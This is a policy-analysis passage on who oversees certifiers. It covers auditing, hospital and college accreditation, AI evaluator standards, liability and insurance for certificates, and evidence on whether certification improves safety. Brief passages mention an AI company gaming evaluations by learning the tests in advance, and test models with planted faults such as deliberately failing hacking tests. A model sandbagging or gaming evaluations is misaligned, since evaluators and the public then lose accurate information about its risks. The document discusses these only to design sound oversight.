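An auditor can reach the right conclusion with too little evidence, so these figures don't mean that 39% of company accounts were wrong. The inspectors also pick riskier audits, so the average audit is probably better. But many of the audits were inadequate even though the firms were registered and knew they might be inspected. The inspections revealed this without a company having to collapse first.

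Firms have also tried to cheat the inspectors. In 2019 KPMG agreed to pay the SEC $50 million, partly because its staff had obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect and improved the paperwork for some of them. An AI company that learned in advance which tests an evaluator would run could do much the same.

Regulators have not always removed auditors quickly after finding bad work. In May 2024 the SEC permanently barred BF Borgers, a small Colorado audit firm, from auditing listed companies and fined the firm and its owner a total of $14 million. The SEC found that the firm's failures affected more than 1,500 filings. The audit oversight board's inspectors had already reported serious deficiencies in the firm's audits, but the firm had kept signing audits.

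### Hospitals and colleges

The Joint Commission, a private nonprofit, accredits most American hospitals, and the hospitals pay it. An accredited hospital can treat patients under Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people, without a routine government inspection. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, checks the Joint Commission by sending state inspectors to a sample of the hospitals the commission has recently visited.

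In 2004 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, compared the two sets of results for 500 hospitals. State inspectors had found serious deficiencies at 157 of them. The Joint Commission had failed to identify such deficiencies at 123 of the 157, or 78%, and missed about 69% of the individual deficiencies. CMS counted a deficiency as missed only if it had probably existed during the Joint Commission's own visit. But all the deficiencies amounted to only about 2% of the requirements the state inspectors had checked. The comparison measured compliance with Medicare's rules, not whether patients fared worse.

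CMS could do little with these results, because the Joint Commission's special status was written into the Medicare law. The GAO asked Congress to change the law, and in 2008 Congress required the Joint Commission to apply for approval like other accreditors. But *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2017 that about 350 accredited hospitals had violated Medicare requirements in 2014, and that the Joint Commission seldom revoked accreditation. An affiliate of the Joint Commission also sells consulting to hospitals, and in 2024 CMS proposed restrictions on such consulting.

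American colleges need approval from a recognized accreditor before their students can get federal grants and loans. One accreditor, the Accrediting Council for Independent Colleges and Schools (ACICS), approved many campuses of Corinthian Colleges, a chain that collapsed in 2015 after officials accused it of inflating its graduates' job-placement rates. ACICS also accredited ITT Technical Institute, which closed in 2016.

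The Department of Education withdrew recognition of ACICS in December 2016. ACICS sued, and in 2018 a judge ruled that the department had failed to consider some of the evidence ACICS had submitted. The new education secretary, Betsy DeVos, then restored recognition. In 2020 *USA Today* reported that ACICS had accredited a university in South Dakota where its reporters could find no students or teachers. The department withdrew recognition for good in August 2022, seven years after Corinthian's collapse.

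ACICS was entitled to have a court hear its case, and the first decision seems to have been careless. But when a supervisor withdraws its approval of a certifier, it also hurts people who relied on that certifier. Colleges ACICS had accredited had to find another accreditor within 18 months or lose federal aid for their students. The Joint Commission was so widely used that dropping it would have left the government with thousands of hospitals to inspect. Removing a certifier causes more disruption when it is large or has few alternatives, and AI evaluators are already scarce.

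### Who supervises AI's certifiers?

Companies now choose AI evaluators mostly by reputation and personal contacts. Shea Brown, who runs the AI auditing firm BABL AI, says in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that clients "can't really tell who's legitimate and who can actually do the work". He would start by building accreditation. His firm might gain from it, but his complaint is easy to believe given how clients choose now.

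An accreditor also needs a standard to check evaluators against. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Fathom that she has to help every client define what a good result is. An accreditor could check that her company is honest and well organized, but it would have no agreed answer to compare her judgement with.

| | What it checks | Can it remove anyone? | Does it test skill on frontier models? |
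|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Certifiers' independence and their auditors' training | Yes, if an accreditor uses it | No |
| AEF-1 | The conditions of a particular evaluation | Not by itself | No |
| Singapore's program | Testing firms' skills, finances and operations | A firm must renew every year | No, it covers applications |
| Britain's consortium | Nothing yet | No | No |
| Proposed auditor of auditors | The work of frontier AI auditors | Yes | It could |

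ISO/IEC 42006 has the strongest oversight system behind it. ISO and the IEC published the standard in July 2025 (ISO, 2025). It adds AI rules to ISO/IEC 17021-1 for certifiers that issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. A certifier may not advise the clients it certifies on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management, or carry out their internal audits under another name. If the same rules applied to AIUC-1, AIUC probably couldn't help a company close gaps and then test it.

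The rules on experience are less demanding. Each auditor needs a university-level education, four years of work in information technology or data protection, at least one year of work related to AI, and 24 hours of relevant training. They must also have spent at least ten days auditing management systems, or taken part in three such audits, in the past five years. An audit team's leader normally needs to have worked under someone who has conducted at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. For up to two years after 2025, ISO allows experience of information-security audits instead, presumably because so few people had audited AI management.

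These requirements should keep out complete beginners. But someone could gain the required year of AI experience on software that sorts invoices, and auditors don't have to show that they can find a dangerous capability in a frontier model. These standards are reasonable for a certificate about procedures. ISO/IEC 42006 requires each certificate to state that it doesn't authorize product labeling.

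One of its rules would also be useful for frontier evaluators. If a client won't show the auditors sensitive records, the certifier must decide whether it can do an adequate audit without those records and, if it can't, tell the client that the audit can't go ahead. Under a similar rule, METR would have had to decide whether it could do without the check on computing power that Anthropic dropped.

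### The evaluators' own standard

AEF-1, a standard the AI Evaluator Forum published in December 2025, covers evaluations of AI systems, not audits of procedures. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* lists staff of METR, RAND, SecureBio and AVERI among the speakers for the forum's launch, so some of the organizations that would follow the standard also helped promote it.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarizes what independent evaluation requires. An evaluator should at least be able to send the model any question, and ideally examine its internals. The evaluator also needs enough time and computing power to explore and repeat tests, and the freedom to choose its methods and present its own results.

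SecureBio, one of the members, has described how it applies these conditions. It asks developers for versions of a model without safety filters or safety training, and says publicly when its access was insufficient. Developers can ask it to remove confidential business information, but they can't have a result removed because it is unfavorable. SecureBio discloses whether any redactions affect its conclusions. It also keeps some test questions entirely private, to check whether a model does better on questions that might have leaked.

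These are good practices, and a reader can check some of them against SecureBio's reports. But SecureBio is vouching for its own work, as a toaster maker does when it puts a CE mark on its product. AEF-1 doesn't provide buyers with an outside inspector, and an evaluator could meet all its conditions and still be bad at finding faults.

Adan and colleagues tried applying AEF-1 from outside to twelve AI evaluation projects in Africa. In one, the Masakhane research community designed tests in six African languages but ran some of them with free credits from OpenAI. Several co-authors worked for OpenAI, and the model providers could have ended access. The team published independently, but it could not count on repeating the work. AEF-1 is meant for judging one evaluation, so it can miss this kind of dependence, which matters more for a certifier that has to evaluate again after every major release.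 Adan and colleagues could not judge several of the other projects, because the public documents had too little detail or the standard was a poor fit.

### Singapore and Britain

Singapore's plan is closer to ordinary accreditation. EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026) reports that Josephine Teo, the digital development minister, announced the scheme on May 18, with a launch planned by the third quarter of the year. The AI Verify Foundation, a nonprofit subsidiary of a government agency, would accredit firms that test generative AI applications for customers such as banks and hospitals.

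According to AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, assessors will compare a firm's testing services with official guidelines and check its finances, track record and capacity. Firms must also commit to doing business in Singapore, a requirement that helps build an industry more than it helps find faults. Firms pay nothing, so the accreditor has no fees to lose by rejecting them. Accreditation lasts twelve months, and the program's description mentions renewal but no way to remove a bad firm sooner.

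The foundation also plans to introduce accredited firms to possible customers, so it would be both promoting and policing them, and a scandal would embarrass it in both roles. It does warn that accreditation doesn't guarantee that an AI system is safe, and that a test doesn't cover later updates. The program grew out of a testing project that, according to GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026), had covered 30 applications in 14 sectors. That experience is useful for checking a bank's chatbot, but it doesn't show that a firm could investigate a frontier developer.

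Britain decided that it was too early to accredit AI assurance firms in general. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) estimates that over 524 companies work in the British market but says the quality of their services is unclear. Officials considered accrediting firms, certifying their testing methods, and certifying or registering individual professionals. They preferred the last option in the near term because there were too few technical standards for the other two. They also worried that certifying a method might suggest that experts agreed on it when they didn't.

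The UK government therefore planned a consortium to write a voluntary code of ethics, identify the skills auditors need, and list the information that assurance firms need from clients. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* reports that the consortium has since started. Its work might eventually lead to a register from which bad auditors could be struck off. Until then, an auditor who breaks the code risks only embarrassment. Accreditation has gone ahead for the narrower job of certifying companies against ISO/IEC 42001, which UKAS describes as part of a global project.

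### An auditor of auditors

Brundage and colleagues want something much stronger for frontier AI. They propose that policymakers create a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modeled on the PCAOB. The government would have the final say over its standards, and it could revoke an auditor's accreditation. They also want a tiered accreditation program with separate endorsements for specialties. As with OSHA's recognition, an evaluator good at assessing biological risks would need to show separately that it understood cybersecurity.

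The PCAOB is a good model mainly because its inspectors look at the audit work itself. The law makes this possible by requiring audit firms to keep their working papers and hand them over. Without that power, a body overseeing AI certifiers would need the developer's consent to see much of what an evaluator saw. For example, a supervisor that read only the public version of METR's assessment of Anthropic couldn't check METR's conclusions from the redacted evidence.

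The body would also need people who could tell a good frontier evaluation from a bad one, and it would have to hire them from the same small pool as the evaluators and developers. It would also be exposed to politics, because the government approval that gives a supervisor its power to remove people also gives officials a way to remove the supervisor. The PCAOB's chair, for example, left in July 2025 after the new SEC chairman asked for her resignation.

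Revoking accreditation would be a weak threat if only one or two evaluators covered a given risk. Regulators of financial auditors face a similar problem, since Arthur Andersen's collapse left only four very large firms. A supervisor of AI auditors would need milder penalties it could actually use, such as publishing its criticisms, requiring a second evaluator to repeat part of the work, or limiting an evaluator to the risks it has shown it can assess.

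It could also test evaluators directly. Accredited laboratories already take part in proficiency tests, in which each laboratory measures the same sample and an organizer compares the results. For AI, the sample would be a model with faults planted by the organizer, such as a habit of deliberately failing hacking tests. The organizer wouldn't need a developer's permission if it used an open-weight model, which anyone can download and retrain.

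Suppose an evaluator is tested on ten planted faults. An evaluator with a 50% chance of finding each one would have only about a 0.1% chance of finding them all. But a very good evaluator, with a 90% chance for each, would find all ten only 35% of the time, so publishing scores would make more sense than demanding a perfect result. An evaluator could still score well on the planted faults and miss one that nobody had thought to plant.

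## Who pays when a certificate is wrong?

A supervisor can suspend a careless certifier, but that doesn't compensate the people harmed by the certificate. They have to sue somebody, and debates about AI certification often confuse whether victims can sue the certifier with whether the certificate protects the firm that holds it from liability.

Courts and lawmakers can decide, in any combination, whether a certificate shields the firm from liability and whether the certifier is liable to victims. Victims do best if they can sue both, since either might be bankrupt. An early draft of California's SB 813 came close to the worst case for victims, in which they can recover from neither.

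### What a certifier owes to strangers

A manufacturer can sue its certifier for breach of contract. The product's users usually have no contract with the certifier, and American courts have been wary of letting them sue it.

*Ultramares v. Touche* (1931) is the classic case. The accounting firm Touche, Niven had certified a balance sheet showing a rubber importer to be worth about $1 million when it was insolvent. The accountants supplied 32 signed copies, knowing their client would show them to lenders. A company called Ultramares relied on one, lent the importer money and lost it. Benjamin Cardozo, chief judge of New York's highest court, refused to make the accountants pay for mere carelessness because he feared liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". Ultramares could still try to prove fraud.

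Cardozo's concern was reasonable, because a certifier can't know how many strangers will see its certificate or how much money they will risk on it. Many American courts have since let a limited group of people sue an accountant who knew they would rely on the work, but the general public usually can't recover purely financial losses.

Courts are more generous to people who suffer physical harm. Section 324A of the Second Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law on injuries, covers anyone who provides a service that they should recognize as necessary for other people's protection. If they do it carelessly, they can be liable for physical harm in any of three situations:

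- Their carelessness increased the danger.
- They had taken over a duty that their client owed to the victim.
- The client or the victim relied on their work, and the harm resulted from that.

In *Hempstead v. General Fire Extinguisher* (1967), a fire extinguisher had exploded, and a federal court in Delaware held that under Section 324A, Underwriters Laboratories, which had approved the design, could be liable if it had been careless. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a woman slipped on her kitchen floor in shoes that carried *Good Housekeeping* magazine's seal. A California appeals court let her sue the publisher, Hearst, for negligent misrepresentation, although Hearst had neither made nor sold the shoes. The court refused to apply the stricter rule for manufacturers, who can be liable for a defective product even if they were careful. Neither court found that the certifier had been careless.

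Suppose a certifier carelessly passes a frontier model, and criminals use it to shut down a hospital's computers. A patient injured because a machine stopped would have a better claim against the certifier than the hospital would for its lost income. Both would still have to show that the certificate made a difference. While certification is voluntary, the certifier could reply that the developer would have released the model anyway. The patient and the hospital would also have to show that the certifier was careless, which is difficult when experts haven't agreed on what a competent frontier evaluation involves.

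Section 324A applies to free services as well as paid ones, so METR couldn't escape it just by refusing fees. METR's better defense would be that it publishes findings and doesn't certify models as safe.

### Implants, a dam and a tanker

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants around the world. TÜV Rheinland provided the certification PIP needed to sell them in Europe, and inspected its premises 13 times between October 1997 and January 2010 without finding a breach of the rules, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin. Investigators later established that PIP had been using an unapproved industrial silicone since October 2002. The Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi N°21-14.843* (2023) records that PIP went into liquidation in March 2010 and that a court later convicted its managers of fraud. The victims had little hope of compensation from the bankrupt manufacturer, so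 many of them sued TÜV Rheinland.

French courts disagreed about TÜV Rheinland for years. An appeals court in Aix-en-Provence cleared it in 2015, but the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for such cases, quashed that decision. The Paris appeals court then held TÜV Rheinland liable, though only for September 2006 to April 2010. In May 2023 the Cour de cassation definitively confirmed that the company had failed in its duties of control, prudence and vigilance, as Le Quotidien du Médecin reported.

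The victims had less success in Germany. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that a certifier in TÜV Rheinland's position had no general duty to make surprise visits or examine the implants, but had to act on evidence that the implants might break the rules. It left most questions of compensation to national law, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected the claim in that case. In 2020 the German court accepted in another case that such a certifier could be liable.

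The possible cost of PIP's fraud illustrates Cardozo's worry about indeterminate amounts. Medical Brief's *German agency must pay up for faulty breast implants* reports that an earlier ruling in Toulon awarded €3,000 to each plaintiff in a case concerning 20,000 victims. If all of them received it, the total would be about €60 million. A victims' lawyer estimated that compensating 400,000 women at €15,000 each would cost €6 billion.

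Litigation over the Brumadinho dam in Brazil is still going on. The dam, which held back waste from an iron mine owned by Vale, collapsed in January 2019, killing 270 people. A Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a separate company from TÜV Rheinland, had declared it stable four months earlier. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *TÜV SÜD criminal investigation in Germany (re role in Brumadinho dam collapse)*, the subsidiary had reported drainage problems in March 2018, and its staff noticed during an inspection that the dam did not reach the required stability factor but switched to a new and faulty method of calculation instead of refusing to sign. TÜV SÜD told Insurance Journal (2021) that it was convinced it had no legal responsibility and that it believed its subsidiary and Vale had followed local laws and standards.

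About 1,500 people are seeking roughly €600 million from TÜV SÜD in a Munich court, which is applying Brazilian law. They argue that a refusal by its subsidiary to certify the Brumadinho dam would have led to evacuations, restrictions on the mine and public warnings. *Brumadinho dam collapse claim progresses following three days hearing in Munich* (2026), published by the claimants' lawyers, Pogust Goodhead, reports that the court announced in May that it would hear a technical expert and witnesses, including TÜV SÜD employees. ECCHR's *Brumadinho-Dammbruch* lists further hearings for December 2, 3 and 10, and *Engenheiros que atestaram estabilidade de barragem da Vale em Brumadinho serão ouvidos* (Nascimento, 2026) reports that the engineers who certified the dam will testify. The court has not yet decided whether TÜV SÜD must pay. German prosecutors have not charged anyone and expect to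 finish their investigation around the end of the year.

The tanker Erika broke up off Brittany in December 1999 and polluted a long stretch of the French coast. RINA, an Italian classification society (a private body that inspects ships and certifies their condition), had certified the ship. RINA argued that it shared the legal immunity of Malta, whose flag the Erika flew, but French courts convicted it of pollution. In 2012 the Cour de cassation upheld a €175,000 fine against RINA. RINA also shared liability with the oil company Total and the ship's owner and manager for about €200 million in damages.

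A month earlier, an American appeals court had ruled for the certifier in a similar case. Spain had sued the American Bureau of Shipping for more than $1 billion over the Prestige, another tanker, which sank in 2002. The judges held that even if the bureau owed Spain a duty not to be reckless, Spain had not produced enough evidence of recklessness. A certifier's liability can therefore depend heavily on where victims sue, and AI models have users in nearly every country.

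These cases also took a long time. After PIP collapsed, its victims waited 13 years for a final French ruling on TÜV Rheinland's responsibility, and the Erika case took almost as long. By the time a court ruled on an AI certificate issued this year, most of the people who decided how carefully to test the model would probably have changed jobs.

Liability can also drive certifiers out of a market. By 2021 TÜV SÜD no longer offered dam safety inspections. That may be no loss if its inspections were bad, but AI evaluators are already scarce.

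### A $2 million fee and a $1 billion loss

Suppose a certifier earns $2 million for assessing a frontier model, and there is a 1% chance that it carelessly passes an unsafe model and that this leads to a $1 billion loss. If the certifier must pay the whole loss, its expected liability is $10 million, five times its fee.

In 1993 an American appeals court rejected a $264 million claim against the American Bureau of Shipping by Sundance Cruises, whose ship had struck a rock. Sundance had paid the bureau $85,000, and the judges treated the gap between that fee and the claim as strong evidence that the parties had never meant the bureau to bear the risk.

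Suppose the certifier could halve the chance of the loss to 0.5% by spending another $1 million on testing. That would reduce the expected loss by $5 million, so the tests are worth doing. But whether the certifier gains from paying for them depends on what it stands to lose.

| Rule | Most that victims can recover from the certifier or its insurer | Certifier's expected cost per job | What it saves through better testing | Is the extra $1 million worth spending? |
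|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | No |
| Cap of ten times the fee | $20 million | $200,000 | $100,000 | No |
| Full liability, but the certifier has only $50 million | $50 million | $500,000 | $250,000 | No |
| Full liability, and the certifier can pay | $1 billion | $10 million | $5 million | Yes |
| Compulsory $1 billion insurance, same premium for everyone | $1 billion | $10 million | Nothing | No |
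| Compulsory $1 billion insurance, premium based on the quality of testing | $1 billion | $10 million | $5 million | Yes |

The extra testing would pay for itself only if the cap were at least $200 million, a hundred times the fee. A cap could therefore seem harsh to a certifier and still be too low to change how the certifier works.

Full liability would make certificates more expensive. If the original $2 million covers only the certifier's ordinary costs, the certifier would need to charge about $12 million, or $8 million with the better testing. A developer with annual revenue of $50 billion could easily afford either, but a startup might be unable to. The more serious problem is that a certifier with few assets can't lose more than it has, so it could charge much less than a careful rival with more to lose.

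Compulsory insurance makes every certifier pay in advance for the risk that its certificates are wrong. The EU AI Act requires notified bodies to carry "appropriate" liability insurance unless their government assumes the liability, but it doesn't specify an amount. Insurance also has to reward good testing. If a careless certifier pays the same premium as a careful one, victims get their money, but the premium gives certifiers no financial reason to prevent the loss.

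The example leaves out reputation, which might be reason enough for a certifier to do the tests anyway. It also assumes that the certifier pays all the damages. If a court made the developer pay 90%, the certifier's saving from better testing would fall to $500,000, and the testing would no longer be worth the money. A certifier that faces ruin for passing an unsafe model but no penalty for failing a safe one might also reject too many safe models. If certification is voluntary, developers would then go without it.

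### How SB 813 lost its shield

Andrew Freedman, a co-founder of Fathom, described the original bargain in Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025). Companies would volunteer to meet a higher standard of care and receive some protection from lawsuits in return. He said certified systems would still carry risk, but less than the industry standard.

Under the first draft, certification at the time of the injury would have been an affirmative defense in lawsuits over personal injury or property damage, so a defendant who proved it would have escaped liability. The law firm Pillsbury called this a legal safe harbor and noted its one exception, for intentional misconduct.

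Analysts for the California Senate Judiciary Committee gave an example of what this might mean. A company buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. One of them kills a pedestrian. The family could not hold the company or the software's developer liable. The certifier might lose its state approval but would face no other penalty under the bill. The analysts added that companies would have a reason not to look for problems in a certified system, because what they found might help show they had caused harm intentionally.

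| Stage of SB 813 | What a developer gained in an injury lawsuit |
|---|---|
| Draft of March 2025 | A complete defense if the system was certified, except for intentional misconduct |
| Amendments agreed in April 2025 | A presumption that the developer had taken due care, which contrary evidence could overcome |
| Version of January 2026 | No special protection |
| Amendments of July 2026 | The court could consider an audit, but it would not settle the case |
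| Law signed on September 9, 2026 | Essentially the same as in July |

The April presumption was already much weaker than it may sound. Anyone suing for negligence normally has to produce evidence of carelessness anyway, and that evidence could have been enough to overcome the presumption.

Successive versions of the bill replaced the defense with the presumption and later dropped the presumption, according to the official summaries collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). By January 2026, the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) listed no protection from lawsuits among the bill's provisions. Its estimate of court costs still mentioned the presumption, apparently left over from the older version.

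The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), has one sentence about injury lawsuits. If an AI system caused harm, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". A developer can tell the jury about the audit, but the jury can still find the developer careless. The sentence doesn't require the audit's result to be favorable, so a victim might also use an audit whose warnings the developer had ignored.

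This probably changes very little, since American courts already tend to treat compliance with an industry standard as evidence of care but not as proof. The Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members represent injured people, got nearly everything they wanted on this point. They had argued against the original defense that if a certifier's standards were meaningful, a company could already argue that following them fulfilled its duty, and that if the standards were inadequate, victims shouldn't lose their rights.

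A coalition of consumer, child-advocacy and technology groups opposed the defense for similar reasons. They warned that a developer would keep its protection even while the state was moving to revoke its certifier's approval. The academics and civil-society experts who supported the first draft argued that AI changes too quickly for traditional regulation, and that legal clarity would encourage companies to meet high standards. Fairness is another argument for some protection, because a developer that did everything the experts asked could still lose a lawsuit if jurors judged its choices with hindsight.

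Industry groups objected to the bill even with the shield. The California Chamber of Commerce said in 2025 that terms such as "heightened care" were unclear, and the trade association TechNet preferred established standards bodies such as ISO. After the shield was removed, TechNet complained that the bill "lacks clear incentives". This was a reasonable objection to a voluntary scheme, although TechNet had opposed the version with the shield, which was the biggest incentive. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, confirms that the final law is voluntary. An audit may still impress customers or a jury, but it no longer guarantees developers any protection in court.

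The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) quotes a letter about a related bill in which the Chamber, TechNet and two other industry associations wrote that auditors should face "reputational and legal consequences" for misconduct and negligence. Developers have a reason to want this, since a liable auditor might have to share the damages. The final SB 813 neither gives victims a new right to sue an independent verification organization nor protects one from being sued, so ordinary negligence law would presumably apply. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), OpenAI supported both bills and the Business Software Alliance opposed them.

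Another California law makes developers somewhat easier to sue. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, explains that since January 2026, businesses that develop, modify or use AI can't defend themselves by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

Victims can still receive some compensation under a safe harbour. Under the federal SAFETY Act of 2002, the seller of an approved anti-terrorism product must carry insurance, and its liability for a terrorist attack is limited to the amount of that insurance. A similar rule for AI could cap a certified developer's liability for carelessness, require insurance up to the cap, and exclude any developer that misled its certifier. Victims of a very large disaster would still bear any losses above the cap, so its size would matter a great deal.

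### Can insurers price the risk?

An insurer that pays claims has a reason to care whether a certificate is accurate, as the early fire insurers did. AIUC is trying to build a business on this incentive by arranging insurance for companies whose AI agents earn an AIUC-1 certificate. If the insurer charges less for agents that do well in AIUC's tests, the companies get an immediate reward for safety. If certified agents cause more losses than expected, the insurer has reason to demand stricter tests or higher premiums.

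How strongly this disciplines AIUC depends on who pays the claims. If AIUC earns a commission and another insurer bears the losses, AIUC has a short-term reason to certify more agents. The insurer could correct this by paying AIUC less when claims are high.

The model should work best for small, frequent losses. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$800 after its chatbot gave him wrong information about a discount. If insurers see thousands of claims like this, they can learn which tests predict them and set premiums accordingly.

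Losses are much harder to insure when they all happen at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses for $1 million each, and each business has a 1% chance each year of claiming the full amount. The insurer expects to pay $10 million a year. If the businesses' failures are independent, it will pay over $20 million in fewer than one year out of 500. But if they all use the same model and it fails for all of them at once, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The average is still $10 million a year, but a small insurer would go bankrupt when the model failed.

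Some insurers have responded by trying to avoid AI risks. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some business policies, although AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions at that time. In January 2026 Verisk, which supplies standard policy wording to American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. These exclusions could help certification if businesses have to buy separate AI cover and insurers sell it only for certified systems. They could also leave businesses without AI cover, in which case insurers would have no reason to care whether a system is certified.

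Catastrophes are the hardest AI risk to price because insurers have almost no past losses to learn from. Even after ten years without a catastrophe, the chance of one could still be as high as about 26% a year, at the usual 95% confidence level. For a $1 billion loss, the fair premium could then be anything from almost nothing to about $260 million a year. An insurer would have to rely on experts' judgement, perhaps including that of the certifier the insurance was supposed to keep honest.

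The nuclear industry had a similar problem in the 1950s, when insurers refused to offer enough cover because they had little experience of reactor accidents. Under the Price-Anderson Act, American reactor operators must now buy $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident cost more than that, all of them would have to contribute to a shared fund, which brings the total cover to about $16 billion. AI developers could set up a similar fund, and since each would pay for the others' disasters, they would have a reason to want strict certifiers. But there are dozens of reactor operators and only a few frontier developers, so each developer would have to promise a much larger share.

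Certifiers also need insurance, and WR Berkley's proposed exclusion extended to policies that cover professional mistakes. If other insurers adopt similar wording, an AI evaluator might be unable to buy the cover that its clients or a government require. A government that wanted to make insurance compulsory would therefore first need to find out how much cover insurers would sell, and might need to provide some itself.

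## Does certification make products and firms safer?

An insurer that charges certified firms lower premiums expects them to have fewer accidents. It could be right even if certification made nobody safer, because careful firms may be more likely to apply. A certificate that is easy to get may instead appeal most to firms with something to hide.

Suppose 1,000 firms make the same product. Half are careful, each with a 1% chance of a serious accident per year, and the other half are careless, each with a 5% chance. Five hundred of the firms hold a certificate.

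| Who holds the certificate | Effect on holders' risk | Accident rate, certified firms | Accident rate, other firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 careful firms, 100 careless | None | 1.8% | 4.2% |
| 100 careful firms, 400 careless | None | 4.2% | 1.8% |
| 100 careful firms, 400 careless | Halves it | 2.1% | 1.8% |

Comparing the accident rates of certified and uncertified firms doesn't show whether certification prevents accidents. Certified firms can have less than half the accident rate of other firms even if the certificate has no effect, if careful firms are the ones that get it. They can also have a higher rate even if certification halved their accidents, if they were more dangerous to begin with. An insurer could profit from a certificate that merely identifies careful firms, but a government that wants fewer accidents needs one that changes what firms do.

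### Crash ratings and deaths on the road

The best results come from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund. It tests cars against published criteria and rates them good, acceptable, marginal or poor. IIHS is a third party, but its ratings aren't quite certificates because no car has to pass. It generally buys the cars itself, so a carmaker can't avoid a bad rating by not applying.

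In the side-impact test, which began in 2003, a 1,500 kg barrier shaped like the front of an SUV or pickup hits the driver's side at 50 km/h. Engineers measure the forces on two dummies and how far the side of the car caves in. In *IIHS Side Crash Test Ratings and Occupant Death Risk in Real-World Crashes*, Teoh and Lund compared the ratings of 72 groups of car models with American crash records from 2000 to 2009. All the models had side airbags protecting the head and torso, so having airbags couldn't explain the differences in death risk.

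Among drivers in left-side crashes, 92 per 100,000 died in cars rated good for protecting the driver, compared with 347 per 100,000 in cars rated poor. After adjusting for the driver's age and sex and the car's type and weight, Teoh and Lund estimated that the risk of death was 70% lower in the good cars than in the poor ones. They counted deaths per crash, so the result can't be due simply to careful drivers buying good cars and crashing less often.

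Ratings from a newer test, in which only the front corner of the car hits a barrier, are less strongly linked to deaths. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) reports that drivers of cars rated good were 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated poor. The crash records don't distinguish corner impacts from other frontal crashes, so the benefit in corner impacts is probably larger.

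Carmakers also seem to have redesigned their cars to do well in the tests. The share of tested vehicles earning a good side rating rose from 17% in 2003 to 100% in 2010. In the corner test, the share rose from about 10% in 2012 to nearly 100% by 2023. The tests weren't the only cause, because carmakers had also promised to fit side airbags and new federal rules were on the way. IIHS was also evaluating its own tests, though with government crash data. But the link between ratings and deaths suggests that the new designs also protect people in real crashes.

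### Accredited hospitals

Lam, Figueroa and colleagues (2018), in *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals*, found much less difference between hospitals approved by private accreditors and those inspected by state agencies. They examined about 4.2 million admissions of patients aged 65 and over at 3,337 accredited and 1,063 state-inspected hospitals.

| Outcome | Accredited hospitals | State-inspected hospitals |
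|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, 15 medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths within 30 days, six kinds of surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgery | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' rating, out of five stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

Lam and colleagues set a strict threshold for statistical significance because they were making several comparisons. Only the differences in medical readmissions and patients' ratings met it, and the difference in medical deaths narrowly missed. If that difference is real, it amounts to one fewer death for every 250 patients, which would be worth having. Their conclusion that accreditation is not associated with lower mortality is therefore a little too firm.

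The accredited hospitals probably had advantages apart from accreditation, since the state-inspected ones were more often small, rural and without an intensive care unit. Lam and colleagues adjusted for size, location, teaching status and patients' illnesses, but couldn't adjust for everything a wealthier hospital can buy. According to Advisory Board (2018), Ashish Jha, one of the researchers, told *The Wall Street Journal* that wealthy, big hospitals are more likely to have Joint Commission accreditation, and that the lack of a large effect "really makes you worry".

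The study compared private accreditation with government inspection, and the private accreditors did about as well. That is mildly encouraging for private certifiers in general, even though the Joint Commission had missed many serious deficiencies that state inspectors found. Because both groups had inspectors, the study can't show that inspection is useless.

The choice of accreditor doesn't seem to matter much either. *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes* (Kayfes, 2026) compared 946 large hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission with 97 accredited by its rival DNV, which visits every year instead of every three. The two groups differed significantly on only one of 24 measures, deaths from heart failure. With 24 tests at the usual 5% threshold, chance would produce about one such difference. Kayfes didn't adjust for other differences between the hospitals, so this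 is weaker evidence than Lam and colleagues' study.

Many studies favor accreditation. Pellegrini (2019), a surgeon who replied to Lam and colleagues, counted 170 articles with a statistical analysis and found that 135 favored accreditation or certification. He argued that researchers should measure the outcomes that accreditation is designed to improve. A systematic review, *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, covers 24 studies of patient outcomes. Fifteen reported benefits, five found no benefit, and no study found harm overall.

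Counting studies doesn't solve the selection problem, because 15 studies that each compare well-run volunteers with everyone else can all be biased in the same way. Lam and colleagues note that much of the earlier research measured whether hospitals followed procedures, many of which the Joint Commission promotes. A hospital that prepares for an inspection should do well on those measures whether or not its patients benefit.

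Researchers can reduce this problem by following the same hospitals before and after accreditation and comparing them with others over the same period. *Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare* reports that such a comparison found no significant improvement overall. Hospital deaths may have risen, possibly because accredited hospitals began to receive sicker patients.

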